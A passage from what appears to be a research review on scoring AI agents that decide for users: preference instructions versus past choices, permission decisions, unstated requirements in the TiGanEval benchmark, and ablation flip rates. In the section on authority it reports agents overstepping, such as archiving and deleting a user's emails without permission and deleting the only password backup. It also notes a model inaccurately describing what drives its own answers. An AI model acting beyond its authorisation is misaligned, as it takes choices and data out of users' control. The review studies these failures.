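Participants earned five dollars for finishing, plus the result of one lottery. The lottery came from a randomly picked set of decisions, which could be the person's own, either agent's, or those of the agent the person had chosen to rely on. Vague instructions could therefore cost them money. They did not know that their second set of choices would be used to score the agents, so they had no reason to make those choices match their instructions. Ellis and Huang excluded six people whose instructions were uninformative and 23 who had pasted text into theirs.

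| Type of pair | Pairs | Agent given past choices | Agent given instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: one lottery is clearly better | 2 | 99% | 95% |
| Hard: the lotteries are close in value | 5 | 69% | 66% |
| Behavioural: tests for inconsistent attitudes to risk | 6 | 70% | 66% |
| All | 13 | 74% | 71% |

The agents given past choices did better than the agents given instructions on every type of pair. The overall gap is statistically clear but small, less than half a choice out of 13. An agent that knew nothing about the person matched 65% of the choices, so most of either agent's matches didn't depend on knowing the person. The instructions added about six percentage points, and the past choices added about nine.

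The agent did as well with just two hard or two behavioural choices as with the written instructions. With two easy choices, its match rate was only 68%, presumably because almost everyone answers those the same way. With all 13 choices, it did about as well as a standard economic model of attitudes to risk fitted to the same data, which had a match rate of 75%.

Ellis and Huang then had Claude write instructions from each person's first 13 choices, under the same directions the person had received. Agents given Claude's instructions matched 73% of the new choices, which was significantly better than with people's own instructions and statistically indistinguishable from the result with the choice data. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. When the researchers repeated the study with GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, but the model matched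 only 71% of choices using instructions it had written itself. It matched 74% using Claude's, so the lower score came from the quality of GPT-5.4's instructions.

Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. The experiment shows that a text can convey those preferences. However, Claude's texts were summaries of recorded choices, so the result does not show whether people lacked the words or did not know what rule their choices followed.

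The paper's other evidence is weaker. The paper says the gap between the two agents "essentially closes" as a person's instructions become more similar to Claude's, but in its regression the predicted gap only falls from 16 points at zero similarity to about 8 at full similarity. Similarity also accounts for only about 1% of the variation between people.

Some people probably do not know what drives their choices, so they cannot ask for it, however well they write. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of a chatbot's answers mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. Features the survey had not mentioned, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities. People's stated priorities did not predict how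 much weight they gave those features.

An agent may also have to choose between what its user wrote and what its user did. Ellis and Huang gave an agent both kinds of information and looked at the pairs where the two led to different predictions. Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Claude was therefore more compliant by the literal standard, though following the instructions could mean choosing against the user's habits.

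### What a mismatch can mean

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, name three steps at which delegation can fail. The person has to work out what they want and convey it to the agent, and the agent has to turn it into the right actions. When an agent's decisions are scored against the user's own choices, a mismatch could also occur because the user might not make the same choice twice.

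Researchers can test for some of these causes by changing one part of the experiment. Better wording raised the match rate in Ellis and Huang's study by two points, so poor wording explains little of the 29% of choices that the instruction-based agents missed. To test whether an agent applied a user's instructions correctly, researchers could ask several other people to apply them to the new cases. If those people agreed with one another but not with the agent, the agent probably misapplied the instructions. Disagreement among them would mean the instructions were too vague to settle the case.

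Only a retest can show how many mismatches come from users who would not repeat their own choices. Ellis and Huang did not include one, although they took five of their first 13 lottery pairs from an experiment on this problem. In that experiment, reported in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people the same questions several times. Even when the repeats came in a row and participants had been warned about them, 71% gave different answers, according to the later overview *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*.

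A retest also helps to set a ceiling on the match rate. Suppose a user has a favourite in every pair and picks it 90% of the time. They would repeat their choice on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the pairs, while an agent that always picked the favourite would match them on 90%. Another user might be certain about 64% of the pairs and toss a coin for the rest. This user would also repeat 82% of their choices, but no agent could expect to match more than 82%. In general, if a user repeats a share *r* of two-way choices and answers independently each time, the best achievable match rate lies in this range:

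*r* ≤ best match rate ≤ (1 + √(2*r* − 1)) / 2

A match rate of 74% would be fairly close to the limit for the user who tosses coins, but well below it for the other user.

Unstable choices might also explain why Ellis and Huang's agents matched people less often when those people showed more preference reversals. The study's behavioural pairs test for reversals such as preferring a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but also preferring a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair only divides both chances by four, so under standard economic theory the preference should not change. Each person could show up to four reversals, and each additional one went with a match rate 4.1 points lower for the agent given instructions and 2.6 points lower for the agent given choices.

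Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more reversals have more complex preferences that are harder to describe. But a person who chose at random would show two reversals on average and also be hard to predict. Retesting could tell the two explanations apart, because complex preferences should produce the same reversals again.

Studies that do retest people find substantial inconsistency. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 people to repeat 17 tasks some weeks later and measured an average accuracy of 82%. Yes-or-no answers had to be identical, while numerical answers earned partial credit:

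accuracy = 1 − |first answer − second answer| / range of possible answers

Moving from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale scores 0.75 under this rule, so the 82% is not the share of answers that people repeated exactly. Averages also don't show how much people differ. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), some participants answered controversial moral questions the same way every time, while others' stability was as low as 50%.

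Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, compare how accurately a model predicts people's survey answers with how consistently people repeat those answers. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted people's answers to a social survey from a two-hour interview and their answers to other questions. It was right 72.8% of the time, while people repeated their own answers after two weeks 79.5% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, so the model closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

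The same information did not help with choices in economic games played for money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29, against 0.28 for guessing the average choice and 0.21 for the retest. People's retest choices matched their original ones more closely than the model's predictions did, so unstable choices explain only part of the model's errors.

### Privacy statements and permission decisions

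In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested written preferences on a more familiar task, granting app permissions. They asked 307 smartphone users in Britain and the United States to write a privacy statement, a short description of how they feel about sharing personal information. The users then decided whether to give well-known apps access to things like their camera, contacts or location. Some requests came with a description of what the user was doing at the time. GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 decided the same requests, once with the user's statement and once without it.

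| Share of 14,682 decisions | GPT-4o, no statement | GPT-4o, with statement | Mistral, no statement | Mistral, with statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and user matched | 66.5% | 70.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| Model allowed, user denied | 16.4% | 10.4% | 10.1% | 6.4% |
| Model denied, user allowed | 17.2% | 19.2% | 22.5% | 23.7% |

The statements raised the match rate by only 2.5 to 4 points, but they made both models less likely to give an app access that the user had refused, and slightly more likely to block access that the user had granted. A user who worries about privacy might value that change even if the match rate had stayed the same.

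The effect also varied greatly between users. With a statement, GPT-4o matched one user on 22% of requests and another on all of them. Adding a statement changed individual match rates by anywhere from a 33-point drop to a 55-point rise. Groschupp and colleagues examined the 20 users with the largest changes. Those whose match rates rose had written firm statements and acted on them. Some of those whose rates fell had written firm statements and then done the opposite, such as promising to share freely and refusing most requests. An agent that followed such a statement would get a poor match rate even though it complied with the instruction.

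Past decisions were less useful here than in the lottery experiment. When the researchers added eight of a user's decisions to the statement, the match rate fell by about a point. The lottery experiment compared choices with instructions, while this test added choices to instructions the model already had. Decisions about one app may also be little help in predicting decisions about another.

Treating the user's first decision as the right answer is questionable in this setting. Users allowed 45% of the requests that Groschupp and colleagues had classed as ones they should refuse, for example because the access had nothing to do with what the app was doing. The researchers also showed users some of GPT-4o's decisions with its reasons. In 611 cases where the model and the user had disagreed about allowing access, users accepted the model's decision 49% of the time and rejected it 42% of the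 time. They accepted it more often when the model had refused access they had allowed (60%) than when it had allowed access they had refused (27%).

These changes of mind do not prove that the model was right, because the users had just read its argument. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model was correct or just persuasive. A control group that reconsidered its decisions without seeing the model's reasons would show how many people change their minds anyway.

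The study's estimate that the model succeeded in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of request, is also too generous in places. It counts as successes all cases where the model and the user made the same choice, plus the disagreements in which other evidence favoured the model. This gives 93.5% for the requests that users should have refused, but the model refused only 86.5% of them. The estimate is higher because it also counts cases where both the model and the user wrongly allowed access.

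### Whether people can predict an agent's choices

People who delegate decisions usually have to judge in advance whether an agent will choose as they would. Ellis and Huang tested this by having participants pick an agent to act for them, either one given their choices or one given their instructions. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that later matched their choices better, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. With about 195 people in this comparison, the result is compatible with anything from no skill to a success rate of about 63%. The test also understates whatever skill people have, because 13 choices are often too few to show which of two similar agents is better.

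Most participants (82%) picked an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate. Those who picked the agent that had been given their instructions expected it, on average, to do better, but it did worse. Participants who picked the agent that had been given their choices correctly expected it to do better, on average, but greatly overestimated the difference.

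*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) examines what people expect of an AI that has no instructions about their preferences. In January 2025, 300 people made nine decisions about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on average for a human user facing the same problems, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the actual average. The chatbot, GPT-4o, was told nothing about the user except that they were busy and might receive tokens worth money.

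| Decision | People's average choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 |
| Guess at two thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 |

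He and colleagues measure relative accuracy by comparing the average prediction (P) with the AI's average choice (Y) and people's average choice (X):

relative accuracy = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

A score of 1 means people predicted the AI perfectly, and 0 means they predicted it would choose exactly as people do. For the gift to a stranger, the prediction was 17.3 tokens from the AI's choice and 4.4 from people's own choice, which gives 1 − 17.3/21.7 = 0.20. That was the highest score in any of the nine problems, so people expected the AI to behave much more like a person than it did.

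Participants also expected the AI to be like them in particular. He and colleagues fitted a line to each problem's data:

prediction = constant + ρ × (own choice − average choice) + error

The slope ρ ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. For the gift, it was 0.35, so someone who gave ten tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. Everyone was predicting the same average, so the right answer did not depend on who was asked. People's own choices were therefore a misleading clue, though someone who knows little about an AI might reasonably use them. People projected their choices onto other people to a similar extent. Experience with AI made no clear difference.

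This matters most for people with unusual preferences. In the simplest version of He and colleagues' theoretical model, the AI always does what suits the average person. A user whose ideal action is a distance θ from the average therefore loses θ² by delegating. A user who projects their own preferences onto the AI to degree ρ expects to lose only (1 − ρ)²θ². If ρ is 0.4, the expected loss is 36% of the actual loss, so the user delegates too often.

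Seeing the agent make mistakes should correct such beliefs, but perhaps slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people were more likely to delegate to an AI if they thought it was more accurate. When they saw evidence about its accuracy, they changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

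### Separating an agent's preferences from its mistakes

A match rate counts every mismatch the same, whether the agent had the wrong priorities or had the right ones and made a mistake. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate wrong priorities and mistakes separately. They gave written instructions about what to care about to three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B). Each of the 23 sets of instructions corresponded to a numerical profile, such as caring only about one's own earnings, or equally about money and the environment.

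The models then played three games with a scripted partner. In one, contributions to a shared fund raised the players' joint earnings at the contributor's expense. In another, contributions that were too small risked a loss for both players, and in the third, overuse could exhaust a shared resource. The method assumes that an agent values the result of a game as follows:

U = (1/10) × { *m* × [(1 − *a*)X + *a*Y] − *i* × |X − Y| + *e* × E }

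X is the agent's own earnings, Y is its partner's earnings and E is the effect on the environment. The weight on money is *m*, and *a* is the share of that weight given to the partner's earnings. The weight on avoiding inequality is *i* (a negative value means seeking it), and the weight on the environment is *e*. The absolute values of *m*, *i* and *e* add up to 1. An agent that followed an instruction to care only about its own earnings would have *m* = 1 and *a* = 0.

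The value of an action also depends on later rounds:

Q(action) = expected [change in U + δ × best value obtainable from the next round on]

A δ below 1 means that the agent gives less weight to later rounds. The method then converts these values into probabilities, because an agent does not always choose the action with the highest value:

p(action) = exp[βQ(action) + *b*R(action)] / sum of the same expression over all actions

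The precision β is 0 for an agent that ignores the values, and high for one that nearly always takes the best action. R is 1 for the action the agent took last time and 0 for the others, so *b* measures a habit of repeating or avoiding the previous action. The final formula allows for short-sighted planning and random lapses:

P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full(action) + ω × p_one(action)] + ε / number of actions

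Here p_full comes from planning over all the remaining rounds and p_one from looking only one round ahead. The agent looks one round ahead with probability ω and picks at random with probability ε.

When an agent chooses between two actions whose values differ by 0.1, with β at 20 and no habit of repetition, it picks the better action 88% of the time. A lapse rate of 10% lowers this to 84%. The agent would therefore match a perfectly consistent user who shares its priorities 84% of the time, even though it understood the instructions completely.

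To estimate the preferences and the decision noise together, Abels and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

P(preferences, noise | choices) ∝ P(choices | preferences, noise) × P(preferences) × P(noise)

"Preferences" stands for *m*, *a*, *i* and *e*, and "noise" for β, δ, ω, *b* and ε. The probability of the choices is the product of P(action) over every action the agent took. Combinations of preference and noise values get more weight in the estimates if they make the observed choices more likely and if they were more plausible beforehand.

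The inferred preferences correlated with the intended ones at between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games, so the models broadly followed their instructions. But a correlation can be high even if the exact weights are wrong. When the intended weight on money rose from one third to one half, the average inferred weight rose only from 0.47 to 0.48. Instructions to care only about the environment produced an average weight of 0.99 in the game with the risk of a shared loss, but only 0.42 in the game with the shared resource.

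Abels and colleagues tested whether these departures were just estimation error by predicting choices they had not used for fitting. The inferred preferences predicted those choices better than the intended preferences did, even after the researchers refitted the noise for the intended preferences. This suggests that the models' choices reflected somewhat different priorities from those in their instructions.

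The separation is still incomplete. A small contribution to the shared fund could come from selfishness or from short-sighted planning, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a unique answer. It can also misread an agent whose preferences include something missing from the formula for U. Repeated choices help, because an agent that decides the same case differently each time must be noisy to some degree. The researchers therefore had each model play 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game ten times. Getting that many repetitions from a human user would be much harder, but even one retest would give some indication of how noisy the user's choices are.

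## Scoring finished work against requirements the instruction left out

A user's choices cannot serve as the reference label when the user doesn't know what the work needs. Suppose an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks a coding agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request is sensible, but the shop's logs show that the first attempt usually did charge the customer and only the reply was lost. A module that just retries the payment will charge those customers twice. Annotators who compared the module with the request could rightly pass it, even though the owner would have to refund the customers.

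*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* introduced a benchmark called TiGanEval in October 2026. Its tasks leave most of the requirements out of the request and then test whether the finished work meets them.

### Stated, inferred and true requirements

The stated requirements are the ones in the owner's request, such as retrying a payment that timed out. The true requirements are everything the finished work must do to succeed, which here includes charging each order exactly once. The inferred requirements are the agent's estimate of the true ones, which it can revise as it reads the logs and runs the code. An agent that follows the literal standard works only from the stated requirements, so it learns of any others only if the owner notices a problem and complains.

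A request can also be wrong. In one task, the owner proposes splitting database text at every comma, even though some quoted values contain commas.

TiGanEval checks each true requirement by program, giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Every task has five:

success = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅

score = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅) / 5

In one of the tasks, an owner wants a nightly check that a company's services still have their approved settings. GPT-5.6 Luna's second attempt met three of the five requirements:

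| Requirement | In the request? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the order of settings, and don't count an unreported setting as a change | yes | 1 |
| Keep a single record for a problem that lasts several nights | no | 1 |
| Close the record when the problem clears, and open a new one if it returns | no | 1 |
| Base the compliance figure on every service in the approved list | no | 0 |
| Remove a list's records when someone deletes the list | no | 0 |

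The score is 3/5 = 0.6, but success is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 × 0 = 0.

### How the tasks work

TiGanEval has 40 software engineering tasks and 24 research tasks. The researchers started with tasks that had complete instructions and had AI agents convert them so that requirements could be left out. One agent chose the true requirements and invented an owner who knew only some of them. Another built the project files and wrote a full and a partial version of the request. Two more looked for leaks and ran trial agents to find out whether failures came from the task or the agent. Human experts then reviewed every task and fixed problems such as files that gave a requirement away or evidence that left it unclear what the work should do. Each task has five requirements. The partial request covers none of them in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%.

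The researchers tested each model under three conditions. In the full condition, the agent got all five requirements in writing. In the partial condition, it got the partial request and a prompt telling it to treat the owner's messages as evidence and to inspect the project. In the literal condition, it got the same partial request with the "Literal" prompt described earlier, which limits the agent to what the owner explicitly asks for.

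When the request is partial, the agent can submit its work up to four times. After a failed submission, GPT-5.6 Terra plays the owner. It receives a description of one consequence of the failure, such as an order charged twice, and writes the next message to the agent. It never sees the score or the list of requirements, and it is supposed to answer "I do not know" to questions the owner couldn't answer.

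To test the simulator, the researchers regenerated 30 of its messages five times each and read all 150 results. They judged that 96% conveyed what the owner had observed and nothing more. One of the six they rejected was a complaint about blank tracking pages that the owner had never seen. This shows that the simulator is consistent, but the researchers acknowledge that real owners may be vaguer or mention their wishes bit by bit. The simulator has little influence on first submissions because it sends a message before then only if the agent asks a question.

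### What the models missed

The table gives the results, in percent, for the eight models the researchers class as frontier models. All columns except the one marked "fourth" refer to the first submission.

| Model | Success, full | Success, partial | Success, partial, fourth | Score, full | Score, partial | Score, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64 | 11 | 30 | 89 | 49 | 32 |
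| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69 | 5 | 28 | 92 | 51 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61 | 3 | 23 | 84 | 42 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 75 | 22 | 59 | 92 | 69 | 35 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 81 | 28 | 63 | 94 | 69 | 48 |
| MiMo v2.6 Flash | 83 | 19 | 45 | 94 | 55 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81 | 25 | 61 | 94 | 66 | 50 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 78 | 11 | 31 | 93 | 58 | 42 |

With the partial request, success on the first submission was 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with the full one. A submission succeeds only if it meets all five requirements, so the success rate fell further than the share of requirements met. Kimi K3 met 92% of requirements with the full request and 69% with the partial one, while its success rate fell from 75% to 22%. If a model met each requirement independently at those rates, its success rate would fall from 0.92⁵, or about 66%, to 0.69⁵, or about 16%, so most of the 53-point drop comes from compounding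 the lower rate across five requirements. Success is still the better measure when one missed requirement ruins the work, such as one that results in a double charge.

On the first submission, agents prompted to treat the request as evidence of what the user wanted scored 15.7 to 34.1 points higher than agents prompted to follow it literally. On the fourth, they scored 7.2 to 24.1 points higher. The literal prompt is unusually strict, so an agent given neither prompt might score somewhere in between.

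The literal agents also met more requirements than the requests stated. The partial requests cover an average of 0.72 requirements out of five, or 14%, but the literal agents scored between 26% and 50%. Either competent work meets some unstated requirements with almost no extra effort, or the agents inferred some of them despite the prompt. If they did infer some, the comparison understates the value of inference.

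Complaints from the owner helped, but agents often fixed the symptom and missed the rule behind it. The frontier models met 45% of the requirements that complaints concerned by the next submission and another 15% by the one after, but left 40% unmet in both. When the same models had those unmet requirements in writing, they met 84% of them, so they could usually do the work once they knew the rule.

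The researchers also assigned a main cause to each of 100 failed attempts. In 25, the agent followed a rule of its own instead of one the project documented. In 21, the agent never corrected a violation that showed up in a test it had run. Agents may therefore need to make better use of evidence they have already seen, as well as look for more.

### How often real requests leave something out

TiGanEval's owners are invented, and its designers deliberately removed the requirements from the instructions. To find out how common such gaps are, the researchers also had annotators read 100 real sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents. In 56% of the sessions, the opening instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. The annotators judged that 52% of the useful requirements users added later could have been inferred before the users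 mentioned them.

For that second figure, annotators counted a requirement as inferable if anything earlier in the session pointed to it, including errors that the agent's own work had produced. The sessions averaged 17 user messages, so a lot of evidence could have built up before a requirement came up. The figure therefore doesn't mean that an agent could have inferred half of the missing requirements at the start. The annotators also knew what the user later asked for, which can make a requirement look more predictable than it was.

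In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) read another sample of 100 SWE-chat sessions and found a problem with the opening instruction in 47. The instruction was incomplete in 24, incorrect in 14 and both in nine, so only 33 omitted something. The two groups share several members, but their samples and definitions differed. Ruan and colleagues counted omissions that would prevent the agent from completing the task correctly. The other study counted important requirements that came up only later, which can reflect a change of mind rather than an omission.

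Ruan and colleagues also report that literal execution would not have been enough in any of the 47 sessions. This follows almost automatically from their definitions, because an instruction that omits something necessary cannot be sufficient. The agents' behaviour is more informative. They followed the instruction literally in 22 sessions, asked about an ambiguity without noticing the underlying problem in 16, and recognised the gap and acted on it in only nine.

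### Whether people can tell what an instruction implies

It is fairer to blame an agent for missing an unstated requirement if a careful person with the same information would have noticed it. Ruan and colleagues collected human ratings that bear on this for BASIS, their benchmark of 390 scenarios in which a user asks for the wrong thing because of a mistaken belief. In one, a user sees an error about a missing software package and asks the agent to reinstall it, but the package is already installed and the program is running in the wrong environment.

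Experts who were new to the scenarios rated how well a reader could infer the items on the scoring checklist from the context alone, and the average was about 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. But the experts could see the checklist, and a conclusion is easier to find in a text once someone has pointed it out. The published ratings also cover how realistic the conversation is and how well the user's belief fits their background, so they partly measure whether the scenario makes sense. The researchers had already regenerated scenarios that a model rated below 4.

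The experts also read ten turns of conversation along with the request, and models needed that context too. GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions met 29% to 41% of the checklist, depending on the subject, when the model was given only the opening observation and request, and 62% to 78% when it was given all ten turns. A rater may therefore be able to infer a requirement by the end of a conversation but not at the start, so a rating of inferability means little without a record of what the rater had read.

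In a separate check on 300 items, people and a model judge agreed closely on whether responses met the checklist, with weighted kappas of 0.83 to 0.88. This agreement supports the scoring, but it isn't evidence that the user's request implied the checklist items.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, had people review three kinds of gap between instructions and work for a benchmark called AgentMonBench:

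| Material | What two reviewers assessed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 484 requirements deleted from task documents | whether the code cited for each requirement implements it | 92.4% |
| 500 changes that made code depart from its document | whether the explanation of the change is accurate | 93.6% |
| 100 real sessions in which a user later objected | which of the agent's decisions the user should have been asked about | 93.0% |

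One deleted requirement concerned how to score unanswered questions in a test, a choice that could reverse the ranking of the models tested. One of the changes replaced exact matching of answers with a looser comparison of meaning. The project's existing tests passed before and after each of the 500 changes, so running only those tests would not have detected any of them.

The agreement is high, but the reviewers had an easier task than finding a gap unprompted. They knew which requirement was missing or which behaviour had changed, except in the real sessions, where they had to identify the decision themselves but had read the user's later objection. They also corrected many model-drafted answers. Only 66.5% of the final links between deleted requirements and code came unchanged from a model, compared with 97.2% of the explanations of changes.

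Models attempted the harder task of identifying which requirements were missing from an incomplete document, given the document and the code. Without aids, the best of eight models, Kimi K3, had an F1 of 0.49, and a tool that organised the evidence raised this to 0.56. None of these studies reports how well people do this task. A direct test would give people TiGanEval's partial requests and project files, ask them to list what the finished work must do, and count the hidden requirements they found.

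### The case for counting them

If a study scores only stated requirements, the module that charges customers twice gets a perfect score. Such scores can make an agent look more useful than it is, since users still have to find and fix violations of the requirements they didn't mention. They may be unable to state a requirement even if the agent asks. For example, the shop's owner doesn't know that the first payment went through, but the agent can find out from the logs.

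Much ordinary work also depends on requirements that nobody writes down. The office manager from the earlier example would be annoyed to find her customers named in a summary for the board, and would not accept that she should have forbidden it. A match rate can detect this kind of failure if the user makes the same decision independently, but few people would redo the whole job to check an agent's work.

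### The objection from authority

An agent that looks beyond the request may do things the user never agreed to. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a woman who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes a list but also archives several threads and deletes some promotional emails. She loses nothing important, but she had asked for suggestions and wanted to decide for herself.

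Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 real cases. For each task, they specified what counts as completing it and which actions the user had not authorised. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% in the others. The researchers did not assign agents to consult the user, so the difference may partly reflect more cautious agents or different tasks.

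Vague requests make the problem worse because an agent always has to infer part of what the user wants, and it can infer too much. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied how clearly an instruction identified the action, its target and its possible impact on other systems. In the runs where agents acted, they affected the wrong target or went further than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the agent and model. In a test from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent asked to tidy a folder deleted the only backup of a set of passwords.

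Users complain more about agents overstepping than about agents asking needless questions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified the delegation failures that users described. In 7.5% of them, agents went beyond the task, and in 4.2% they took consequential steps without permission, but in only 1.2% did they ask when they should have acted. However, people may not bother to report an unnecessary question.

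The objection is weaker against requirements about how to do the requested work. Checking whether a payment went through before retrying it is part of writing a good retry module. Refunding customers the shop had already charged twice would be a separate decision about the owner's money, so the agent should report the problem and ask. An agent that issued refunds anyway could still get full marks on TiGanEval's five checks, unless one of them forbade refunds. Zhang and colleagues score completion and authorisation separately, so that success on one doesn't hide failure on the other.

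### Who decides what the true requirements are

The other objection is that the word "true" gives too much authority to a list the benchmark's designers wrote. They told the agent that planned TiGanEval's tasks to choose requirements any reasonable owner would need, and experts reviewed the result, but no actual owner was involved. The simulated owner is part of the same design and cannot reject a requirement as unnecessary.

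Some requirements, such as not charging people twice, hardly need an owner's approval. Others are conventions. In the nightly check, for example, a problem that clears and then returns must get a new record, though a competent programmer might have reopened the old one. The project's recorded runs show this convention, so it is reasonable to expect an agent to follow it, but an owner might still accept work that reopens the old record.

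Hidden tests for coding agents have caused disputes of this kind. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) describes tests that fail correct code because a new function's name doesn't match the one in the reference solution, even though the instruction never specified that name. It also recounts how OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after finding underspecified prompts and overly restrictive tests. Benchmark designers can add the missing names to the instruction, but adding too much gives away part of the solution.

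*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing tool that writes new tests from a task's instruction, keeps those that the reference solution passes, and has a second model reject any that demand behaviour the instruction does not require. If the instruction only implies a requirement, the tool can report a defect in the instruction instead of a failure by the agent. In one task, the instruction says to write output to a named file but doesn't explain what to do if the file's name contains a colon. The reference solution handles such names but many agents' solutions do not, and Yao and colleagues treat this as a defect in the instruction.

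The same audit shows that fixed tests can also be too lenient. Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 solutions that had passed benchmark tests and found that 34.4% violated a requirement of the task. A hidden test suite can therefore accept work that breaks a rule in the instruction, as well as reject work for a choice the instruction left open.

The objection to TiGanEval's requirements also applies to Zhang and colleagues' list of unauthorised actions. Researchers decided what each user had allowed, although they based this on documented cases. Both benchmarks would be more convincing if people who give such instructions reviewed the lists. Owners could say whether they would have accepted work that missed one requirement.

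Scoring stated and unstated requirements separately would also let readers decide how much weight to give each. GPT-5.6 Luna's second attempt at the nightly check would score one out of one on the stated requirement and two out of four on the unstated ones, instead of a combined 0.6.

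## Ablation experiments: removing, sampling and rewriting parts of the instructions

Checking a model's output can show that it meets a requirement, but not whether including that requirement in the instructions made any difference. An ablation experiment tests this, usually for one part of the instructions at a time. TiGanEval uses the same idea when it compares full and partial requests, but its partial requests leave out several requirements at once.

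### Measuring a flip rate

The researcher splits the instruction into parts and samples several outputs from the full version. They then remove one part, leave the rest unchanged and sample again. The flip rate is the share of the new outputs whose decision differs from the usual one under the full version:

flip rate = new outputs with a different decision / all new outputs

The "decision" can be anything a researcher can identify in every output in the same way, such as a number, an approval or whether a piece of code contains a loop.

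In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) give a small example in which the model Opus 4.7 has to work out how many hours two people need for a 360-piece puzzle if one places four pieces a minute and the other half as many. Together they place six a minute, so the answer is one hour. The prompt also includes an instruction to give a smaller number, even if the calculation suggests otherwise.

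| Part removed | Five sampled answers | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | |
| Size of the puzzle and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 |
| Request for the answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 1.00 |
| Instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 |

The request for hours had the most influence. With the full prompt, the model did not follow the instruction to give a smaller number, so removing that instruction changed nothing.

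The result for the puzzle's size and the working speeds is harder to interpret. The answer can't be calculated without them, but the model still gave the answer 1 in four out of five cases, apparently because it defaults to a small number of hours. A low flip rate therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't use a part, since it can reach the same answer in a different way when that part is removed. If the puzzle had taken seven hours, the flip rate would probably have been much higher.

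The researchers also asked the model which part would change its answer most if removed. It chose the instruction that told it to give a smaller number, although it had ignored that instruction in all five samples from the full prompt. Six frontier models scored 81% on average on questions of this kind, so a model's answer can help in choosing which part to test, but it can't replace the test.

### How much five samples can show

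Zero flips in five samples sounds conclusive, but it leaves room for a large effect. If the true flip rate is *p* and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − *p*)⁵. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at the usual level of confidence:

(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

The instruction to give a smaller number could therefore change up to about 45% of answers and still produce no flips in one experiment out of 20. A researcher needs 29 samples without a flip to bring this limit below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%.

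By the same calculation, five flips in five samples put the true rate for the request for hours above 55%. The example therefore shows that this request mattered more than the instruction to give a smaller number. It doesn't show the same for the puzzle's size or the working speeds, because one flip in five and no flips in five could easily come from the same rate.

Outputs also vary when the instruction stays the same. In another example from Zeng and colleagues, the model wrote five versions of a function that finds the largest item in a list, and two used an explicit loop. After the researchers added a request for three extra variables with names such as "for_", all five new versions used one. The researchers compare the most common result before and after, so they count this as a flip. But if the added request had no effect, the seven loops among the ten outputs would still be split this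 way about one time in 12. A study can guard against this by sampling the full instruction twice and reporting how often the two results differ.

### Influence is not compliance

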